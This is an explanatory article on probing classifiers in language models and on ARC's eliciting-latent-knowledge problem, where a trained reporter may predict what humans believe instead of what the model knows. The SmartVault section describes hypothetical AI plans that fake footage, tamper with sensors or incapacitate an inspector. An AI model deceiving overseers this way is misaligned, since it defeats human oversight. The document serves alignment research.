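# The reporter-as-probe problem in eliciting latent knowledge

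## Probes, and whether they read a model or learn the task

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and an observer can't tell what they stand for just by looking at them. Researchers often use probes to find out. They run a large model on many examples, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train a much smaller model (the probe) to predict some property of each example from those numbers alone, using labels supplied by people. If the probe predicts well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the large model represents the property internally. The method matured in research on language and has since spread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), for instance, describes linear probes as a candidate tool for detecting deception in language models, since they take little compute and don't require changing the model.

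Because a probe is trained on labels, a high score can be explained in two ways. The large model may already have computed the property, so that the probe only had to pick up the answer, or the probe may have learned the labelling task itself, using the large model's numbers as input. From 2019, language researchers argued about how to tell these cases apart and whether they are distinct. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, raised a related worry in AI safety in its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of giving people access to what a model has computed. The worry was that a trained "reporter" might predict what a human would say.

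### Representations, layers and probes

Neural networks compute in stages called layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A representation is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input, usually at one layer. At each layer, a language model typically computes one such vector for every word of a sentence.

ELMo, the language model at the centre of the early dispute, is an example. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained it on roughly 30 million sentences, without giving it any grammar, to predict each word from the words before it and, in the other direction, from the words after it. ELMo produces vectors at three levels for every word in a sentence. The lowest level depends only on the word's characters. The upper two come from recurrent layers that process the sentence in both directions, so they also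 depend on the surrounding words.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love chess", so a vector has to reflect the context to distinguish the two. The researcher feeds ELMo sentences from a treebank, a collection in which annotators have marked the grammar of every word, and keeps, say, the first recurrent layer's vector for each word. ELMo's weights stay frozen. The probe receives one vector at a time, without the sentence, and has to output the annotators' part-of-speech tag for that word.

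The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix A and adds a constant b to get one score per tag, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: softmax(Ah + b). A multilayer probe first passes the vector through one or more hidden layers, as in softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative values to zero. This lets the probe combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot, and with enough hidden units even one hidden layer can represent practically any function.

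Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes for the intermediate layers of a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the general idea to 2015 work on word vectors. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues ran linear probes on seventeen tasks. The probes were competitive with purpose-built systems in many cases, but failed on tasks that needed fine-grained linguistic knowledge. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) reports part-of-speech tagging accuracies between 97.2 and 97.4 percent across several architectures, with the highest in the lower layers.

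An accuracy like 97 percent means little without a baseline. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman probed networks whose contextual layers were untrained and got almost the same tagging accuracy as with trained networks. They hypothesized that a classifier with plenty of labelled data memorizes configurations of words together with their tags. When they reduced the probe's training data, the trained networks gave clearly higher accuracy.

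### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure the probe's own contribution. They point out that if a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it, given plenty of labelled examples. In a blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, from which nobody concludes that the camera learned to classify images.

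The post also gives a toy example of a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model whose representation consists of two symbols, M and N, which do not separate R from S. A probe given only M and N will reveal that gap. Real representations are richer, and a probe can nearly always recover the identity of the word from them. The probe can then memorize which words are R and which are S, and it will score well on a distinction that the model does not make.

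A control task measures how much a probe can achieve in this way. Hewitt and Liang build one by giving each word type (the word as a dictionary entry, not a particular occurrence) one of the real task's 45 tags, drawn at random with the frequencies the tags have in the corpus. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence, so "love" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. No language model can have learned these random assignments beforehand, but because they are fixed, a probe can still learn them word by word if the vector identifies the word. The ceiling on performance is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

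Selectivity is then a subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English. The default multilayer probes had 1,000 hidden units per layer. The last three rows show probes with a tighter size limit, which Hewitt and Liang chose using selectivity.

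| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units per layer | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default probes perform almost identically on the real task but very differently on the control task, where the multilayer probes learn an arbitrary scheme nearly as well as they learn English grammar. Even the linear probe gets 71 percent of the random tags right, which is a lot of memorization for a model with no hidden layer.

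Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized words when it trained on the real tags, not that it did, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the multilayer probe's gain of a tenth of a point over the linear one comes from ELMo or from the probe's extra capacity.

Linear probes are not always the best choice, either. Hewitt and Liang ran a second task, in which the probe must find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0 percent accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3 percent but had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the control than on the real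 task. Even after tuning, the most accurate probe had two hidden layers and reached 92.8 percent, against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. A bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of what ELMo encodes about syntax trees.

Some ways of restricting a probe improve selectivity more than others. Dropout, then the most popular method, randomly blanks out part of the probe's input during training. It did almost nothing for the multilayer tagging probes, and with two hidden layers selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Researchers normally use dropout to stop a model from doing well on training data but badly on test data, and a probe that has memorized a list of words can do well on both because the same words come up again. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked at the right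 strength, especially for finding parents. Cutting the number of training sentences helped for tagging but greatly reduced accuracy at finding parents.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at the probes' mistakes. The multilayer probe was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but worse on names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun although the annotators had marked it singular. They guess that the probe itself combined one sign that the word was part of a name with another that it was plural, which a linear probe is less able to do.

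Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers of ELMo. As in several earlier studies, probes on the first recurrent layer tagged parts of speech slightly better than probes on the second, with the linear probe scoring 97.2 percent against 96.6. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. A natural explanation is that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, since most words have one usual tag. The second-layer probe therefore reaches almost the same accuracy with less help from word identity.

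A third set of vectors came from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.1 percent of words correctly from those vectors and 97.0 percent from ELMo's second layer. These accuracies give no sign that training taught the second layer anything about parts of speech, but selectivity was 8.8 for that layer and only 1.6 for the untrained network. In the blog post, Hewitt describes the comparison of ELMo's two layers as consistent with the word-identity explanation, and as reopening the question of which layer represents parts of speech better without settling it.

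Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, just 19.80 points below its score on the real one. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst of the methods compared, though a separate experiment had suggested it was the best. Hewitt and Liang's own results also contradict the assumption, since the same linear probe gets 71 percent of the random tags right from one layer of ELMo and about 65 percent from the next. If only the probe mattered, it should do equally well on both layers. Control accuracy is still useful, but it seems to measure how well a particular probe can extract word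 identity from a particular representation, not a property of the probe alone.

### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that the whole contrast rested on a mistake. Informally, people describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about some property. Information theory has an exact quantity for that, the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

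I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the average uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.

Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, because that would require the true probabilities of the tags given each vector. A probe supplies estimates of those probabilities. Its average loss, the cross-entropy, is at least H(T | R), and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is zero only when the two match. So H(T) minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound gets tighter as the probe improves. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size, because a deliberately weak probe gives a worse estimate. And if a probe has learned to predict tags from R, then R contains information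 about tags. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

Their next argument undermines probing itself. It uses the data-processing inequality, the basic theorem that processing cannot add information. In symbols, I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) for any function f. Someone who has the sentence S can compute f(S) and make any guess about its syntax T that f(S) would support, so having only f(S) is never an advantage. BERT, a widely used language model, is such a function because it computes its vectors from the sentence alone. Its vectors therefore hold no more information about syntax than the sentence does.

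They also hold no less, given one assumption: that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact collision is vanishingly unlikely (they set aside the finite precision of real computers). If the vectors never collide, BERT has an inverse, a function that recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality twice gives

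I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Since the chain begins and ends with the same quantity, every term in it is equal.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of BERT's representations. It applies equally to a network with random weights, provided it keeps sentences distinct, and to an encryption scheme. A perfect probe would get the same score on all of them, and that score would measure a property of English. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that probing, as they define it, may not be a well-grounded enterprise.

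They still wanted a baseline, and in place of control tasks they proposed control functions. A control task changes the labels and leaves the representation alone. A control function c leaves the labels alone and changes the representation, throwing some of it away. The ones they used discard the context and keep only which word it was. The gain is the difference in information:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

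The gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. With perfect probes, it equals the information the rest of the sentence adds about the tag once we know the word, which is again a property of the language.

Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText's, which are fixed for each word regardless of context, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain on labelling grammatical relations, which depends more on context, was about 12 percent. The researchers conclude that part-of-speech tagging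 is a poor test of what context adds, because words are mostly unambiguous even without it.

In several languages, though, the estimated gain was negative (−0.13 bits in Turkish and −0.11 in Tamil), even though a negative gain is impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues' explanation is that a probe with a finite training set cannot find everything in BERT's vectors, while the simpler fastText vectors are easier to learn from.

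The theory behind the reply ignores how hard information is to extract, but its experimental measurements depend on that difficulty. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, granting that BERT may make syntax *easier to extract* than the bare sentence does. They urge future work to define ease of extraction rigorously, but do not attempt a definition themselves.

They also had narrower complaints about control tasks. Giving each word type a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a real problem, so the best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Rewarding selectivity therefore means rewarding probes that are bad at memorizing, yet memorizing is a good part of knowing a language. This is a fair point about linguistic competence, but a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang, whose concern was whether the memorizing happened in ELMo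 or in the probe.

### A defence of the contrast

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, answered in the same mathematical language. Rearranging the formulas above, they write the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p stands for the true probabilities of the tags given the representation and q for the probe's. The first term is fixed by the labels. A low loss can therefore come from a representation that is rich in information about the tags (a large I) or from a probe that fits the task closely (a small KL), or from both. Zhu and Rudzicz identify these with Hewitt and Liang's two explanations and conclude that the contrast is valid, provided the "or" allows both at once. Pimentel and colleagues had said in a footnote that they took it to be exclusive, so a little of the disagreement was about a conjunction.

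The defence establishes less than it might seem to. A small KL term means that the probe has extracted the information in the representation, which both sides want. The memorization that worried Hewitt and Liang falls under I(T; R) instead, because the vector contains word identity and whatever a probe predicts from word identity counts towards that term. The decomposition does show that the loss alone cannot measure how much information a representation holds, because the KL term is unknown, so some control is necessary.

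Zhu and Rudzicz then compare the control task with the control function. For each, they subtract the real task's cross-entropy loss from the control's. The result estimates the information of interest, with an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. The errors for the two methods differ only by terms that depend on the randomization and on how common each tag is, not on the representation. In that sense the two methods are equivalent.

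However, the proof assumes perfect randomization, meaning that the control labels are independent of the representation and the control function destroys all information about the tag. Neither original method meets its condition. Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the word, which the vector encodes, so a probe can get 92.8 percent of them right. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions keep the word, and with it most of the information about its tag.

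The experiments are also less decisive than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish and checked whether the two criteria ranked the settings alike. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control. But those correlations are also low (between 0.06 and 0.18), so the more natural reading is that all these criteria rank probes quite differently.

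### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had meanwhile proposed measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a good probe, she needs few bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Summed over the data, this is the probe's loss. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to cover the probe as well. The total number of bits is the description length, which is larger if the probe needs a complicated rule to reach its accuracy.

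Voita and Titov give two ways of working out the bill. In the variational code Alice sends the probe's weights, each with only as much precision as it needs, and then the labels:

length = KL(β ‖ α) + expected loss on the labels

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. In the online code, nobody sends weights. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels uncompressed, both train the same probe on them, and she uses that probe to compress the next portion. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat with larger portions until the data runs out. If the labels follow a strong regularity, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

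They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's own set-up, with the two-hidden-layer probe that had shown low selectivity. On ELMo's lowest level, which has no context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). But the random tags had a longer description length, 267 kilobits against 163 for the real ones under the variational code. On the first recurrent layer the gap was much wider, at 470 against 85. The online code gave similar figures. The variational method also prunes units that the probe does not need, and there it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

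Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on the lowest level, accuracy failed to favour the real task in eight, while description length favoured it in all ten. Changing the random seed even changed which recurrent layer had the better accuracy.

Description length is consistent with the information-theoretic argument. Mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, but two representations with equal mutual information can still need rules of very different length. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the result still depends on the choice of prior distribution over weights, and that a suitable prior can favour almost any probe. Description length also doesn't resolve the puzzle about ELMo's layers. The real tags take fewer kilobits to encode from the first layer than from the second (85 against 103),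 but so do the random ones (470 against 612), so the first layer's advantage may still come from easier access to word identity.

### Ease of extraction

By this point the two camps were closer to agreement. *Pareto Probing* concedes that maximizing accuracy alone reveals something about sentences and nothing about representations. It also shows that simplicity alone is no better as a criterion, because the representation from which a very simple probe can extract the most is a one-hot code, which gives each word its own coordinate and contains no linguistic knowledge. It proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and comparing the whole curves.

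*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) formalizes ease by defining information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. The uncertainty about Y given R is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty. Intercepted messages in cipher, for example, have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. If V contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, say, the theorem that made probing look pointless no longer applies, because processing can add usable information by putting a property into a form that a linear predictor can use.

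Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took up this definition in *Conditional probing*. They replied to Pimentel that the data-processing inequality shows that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They also returned to the two layers of ELMo, training one probe on the context-free word vector alone and another on that vector together with the layer under study. The difference between the two probes' results measures what the layer adds to the word vector. With an ordinary baseline, the first recurrent layer scored 0.20 bits on coarse part-of-speech tags and the second scored 0.16. With the word vector included, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, so word identity explained about half of the gap.

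Pimentel also changed position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) observe that the earlier argument holds only in the limit of unlimited data, where nobody would need a pretrained model. They replace the ideal observer with one that starts out ignorant and learns from a given number of examples. The data-processing inequality fails for such an observer, and BERT's vectors can be more informative than the sentence itself, or less informative when examples are scarce.

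Nobody has found a neutral choice of probe family, and there may be none. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes the same trade-off that Hewitt and Liang faced: linear probes miss structure that a representation encodes nonlinearly, and a probe that can approximate anything may succeed by learning the task itself. In practice, researchers state which probe family and control they used and report results relative to both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that the probe could not find the property at that point in the network.

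Researchers have changed the controls to match the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of language models as they reason step by step, to predict which states will lead to success when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore assigns random labels by position, as Hewitt and Liang did by word, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

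The researchers in this dispute all accepted the annotators' tags as correct. They disagreed about how a probe arrives at those tags, how much work that takes, and how much of the work the larger model has already done. (Whether the larger model uses the property in its own predictions is a separate matter.) Accepting the tags is reasonable for parts of speech, because trained annotators can see the whole sentence and make few systematic mistakes. Hewitt and Liang use deliberately wrong, random tags only as a baseline, subtracting a probe's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the annotators' tags, which are assumed to be correct.

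## How a reporter can predict the human instead of reporting the model

Unlike part-of-speech tagging, the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) involves questions that people cannot label reliably. They cannot see what is happening, although a model may have worked it out. The report sets the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

### The SmartVault

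The SmartVault contains a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and actuators that can work together to stop a thief. Its owner can watch the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The core of this system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect if the vault carries out those actions. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system can then search through many action sequences and carry out the one whose predicted footage looks best. Nobody has to understand the plan, so the vault can use plans too complicated for people to follow.

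A plan can produce good footage without protecting the diamond, for example by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The search scores only the footage, so a plan that only appears to protect the diamond can score as well as one that does.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. A capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor. It could even defeat a human inspection by incapacitating the inspector and writing the report itself. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

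They would rather use what the predictor has already computed. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast the footage correctly. In this loose sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering (a later section discusses what that word can mean). If the owner could ask "Is the diamond in the room?" and get an answer that drew on this computation, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody could work out how the theft happened.

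### The reporter and its training data

The reporter answers such questions. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what will happen and then turning the result into video. The reporter is a second output, or "head", that shares that first stage with the video output. It takes a question and the predictor's internal computation and produces an answer, much as a probe takes a representation and produces a label.

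Like a probe, the reporter needs labelled examples. But for the most sophisticated plans, people often can't tell whether the diamond is still there, so many of their labels would be wrong. The baseline in the ELK report is to train only on cases that people can judge with confidence. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people can follow everything from the footage and the actions. This AI might sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. The reporter then trains on correct answers, some of them about tampering, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about plans that people can't follow.

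Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. They also don't count far-fetched failures against the baseline. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then outputs "banana" would fit all the earlier data, but they expect ordinary regularization (penalties or restrictions that favour some solutions over others) to rule it out. To show that the baseline can fail, they need a wrong rule that a model might plausibly learn.

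### Two Bayes nets

To find such a rule, they need to know how the predictor and the human labellers reason. They assume that both use Bayes nets.

A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, which is then one of its "parents". For every node, the net gives the probability of each value, given the values of its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

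P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose the owner thinks in terms of three nodes: whether a thief takes the diamond, whether someone tampers with the camera, and whether the footage shows a diamond. The first two nodes have arrows to the third. For a plan that looks harmless, the owner puts the chance of theft at 10 percent and the chance of tampering at 0.1 percent, and treats them as independent. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has tampered with the camera, so the chance of seeing a diamond is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001.

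Inference goes in the other direction, from what the owner sees to what caused it. If the footage shows a diamond, the chance that a thief has it is 0.0001 / 0.9001, or about 1 in 9,000, so the owner concludes that the diamond is safe. Inference in a large net can be extremely hard because there are so many possible explanations to weigh, so a realistic system would have to approximate.

The predictor's net in the test case is much larger. It has nodes for the actions and for the first and second parts of the video, and its other nodes may represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of the diamond. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and outputs the distribution for the second part of the video. The labellers have their own net. They see the actions and both parts of the video,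 infer the probable values of their nodes, and answer the question from the relevant ones.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would reason in a much messier way. But they think a realistic predictor would probably do something like this some of the time, and they see no reason why messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

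The desired reporter is the direct translator, which works out the value of each node in the human net from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human node to the category that covers that location. It then answers the question from the human nodes, as a person would.

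Christiano and colleagues don't know how to specify these functions precisely in general, or how to show that they exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because they correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to translate from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net.

The human simulator uses only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predictor's forecast of the second part. It feeds these into a copy of the human net, infers what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. It ignores whatever else the predictor has computed about the room.

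In an ordinary case, the vault keeps the thief out and the footage shows an undisturbed diamond. The predictor's nodes place the diamond at the coordinates of the pedestal. The direct translator reads those nodes, maps the location to "inside the SmartVault" and answers "yes". The human simulator runs the owner's inference on the predicted footage, gets a 1 in 9,000 chance of theft, and also answers "yes".

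In the tampering case, the thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, so quickly that no frame captures it, and leaves with the real one. The actions involved look harmless to the owner. The predictor's nodes now place the diamond in the thief's pack, so the direct translator answers "no". But the predicted footage is the same as before, so the human simulator repeats the same inference, gets the same 1 in 9,000, and answers "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* states that if two worlds produce identical observations, the human simulator gives identical answers about them.

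| Case | Diamond's location in the predictor's net | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault keeps the thief out | On the pedestal | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond openly | In the thief's pack | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Thief hides the theft behind a screen | In the thief's pack | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

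An appendix to the ELK report gives a fully specified version, using Conway's Game of Life. This world consists entirely of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and at every step fixed rules update each cell according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in large blocks. They explain the changing counts in terms of objects that move, flicker and collide, and each kind of object is in fact a particular pattern of cells.

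Someone now asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. Let h be a possible history of all the cells, and P(h) the probability that the predictor gives it. Each reporter computes a sum over all histories:

direct translator = Σ P(h) × [1 if h has the object's pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0]

human simulator = Σ P(h) × Q(object at that place and time | the counts in h)

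Here Q is the probability a person would assign after seeing the counts. The formulas differ only in their last factor. If the counts leave people certain, and they are right, Q is 1 where the pattern is present and 0 where it is absent, so the two reporters give the same answer.

### Why the training data cannot separate them

Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The baseline trains only on cases that people judge confidently, so suppose for now that their judgments are always right. Then the direct translator, which gives the true answer, and the human simulator, which gives the human's answer, agree on every training example. They therefore have exactly the same loss, no matter how many examples of this kind are added.

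The outcome then depends on the training method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues don't argue that training would produce the human simulator. They argue that nobody has a good reason to rule it out. The direct translator might seem the simpler of the two, because it doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning. But a larger predictor may need a more complicated translation, while the human model stays the same size. (Attempts to tip the balance with penalties come later.)

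If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing. The reporter approves any plan whose footage would convince a person, so the search still favours tampering wherever that is the easier way to get good footage.

### Errors in the labels

Even this tie holds only if the labels have no systematic errors. People produce the labels by watching video, so a rule that predicts what people conclude from video is, in a sense, the correct rule for producing them.

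Suppose people label 10,000 cases, and in 20 of them they mistake a good fake for the diamond. The direct translator is marked wrong on those 20 cases because it answers truthfully, while the human simulator makes the same mistakes as the labellers and gets a perfect score. The human simulator gains nothing from random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, because nothing in the footage predicts them. But it can copy any mistake that people make regularly, and a larger dataset with the same rate of mistakes favours it even more. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a long list of true and false answers, one of which has the wrong label. The rule "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" fits the whole list, while "tell the truth" fails on the mislabelled answer.

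Although label errors matter, Christiano and colleagues mostly set them aside. Their main reason is that the baseline can fail even with perfect labels. They also expect that any method which reliably favoured the direct translator on perfect data would tolerate a few errors, and until someone has such a method it is hard to say how clean the labels must be.

They are also fairly optimistic about reducing errors, and an appendix suggests several ways to do it:

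- Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that a reporter doesn't lose marks for failing to copy arbitrary human choices.
- An AI critic could point out how a person's judgment might be wrong. The person could then decline to judge, which does no harm as long as enough confident cases remain.
- A reporter that learns from fewer examples can tolerate a higher error rate. If it needs only 10,000, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do, whereas a billion examples without a single error would require a rate of about 1 in a billion.
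- If a handful of examples decides which reporter training finds, researchers may be able to detect their unusual influence and either check them again or throw them out.

These proposals haven't been tested in experiments, and some could backfire. For instance, sharing parameters with the predictor might let a reporter learn from fewer examples, but it could also make the human simulator easier to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same failure earlier, put more weight on label quality. According to Christiano and colleagues, he expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels would always involve the person who gives them. They regard this as a disagreement about which part of the problem to work on first, though anyone who trains a reporter on real labels has to deal with both.

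### One plausible failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, here the baseline. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, here a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation (the direct translator), and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead (the human simulator). The builder can still object that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another strategy.

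A single plausible case is therefore enough to defeat a strategy, however unlikely it is, but the failure must be clear. The model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and in some sense know better. Whether a diamond is in a room usually has a clear answer. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, it would be less clear whether a robbery had taken place, so the breaker can't use cases like that.

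Commenters discussed this restriction on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report. Ajeya Cotra explained that a theft by incomprehensible technology still counts, provided people can understand that the diamond is gone. Charlie Steiner worried about assuming that people are competent to judge every question of interest until something goes wrong. He pointed out that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, and that a system under pressure to find exceptions may well find them. Separately, Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could be unambiguous if no observation could settle it. Christiano replied that "no ambiguity" had no precise definition, but that existing strategies already failed in cases where nobody would dispute the right answer.

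Researchers set such a demanding standard because they fear that methods which work on AI systems of roughly human ability will fail soon after systems pass that level, before there is time to develop new ones. The standard also saves time, because researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

A counterexample doesn't show how often a strategy would fail in practice. The SmartVault argument shows that the baseline isn't guaranteed to work, but it could still work on most actual models. Christiano and colleagues recognize that some people who are optimistic about AI safety expect it to. They were not pessimistic themselves, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

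The Alignment Research Center later applied the same standard to outside proposals. In early 2022 it offered prizes for new strategies and received 197 submissions. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame all the counterexamples they had listed so far. When the center published the results, it described further counterexamples to the winning strategies.

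### Earlier versions of the argument

Christiano had been working on this problem in blog posts earlier in 2021. He imagined training a model to do some task and also to answer questions about the world, with training limited to questions that people can answer reliably. He hoped the model would learn the "intended" policy of honestly reporting what it had worked out. He worried that it would instead learn the "instrumental" policy of giving whatever answers lead to a low loss, for example by predicting what a human would say. Many of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to learn the intended policy.

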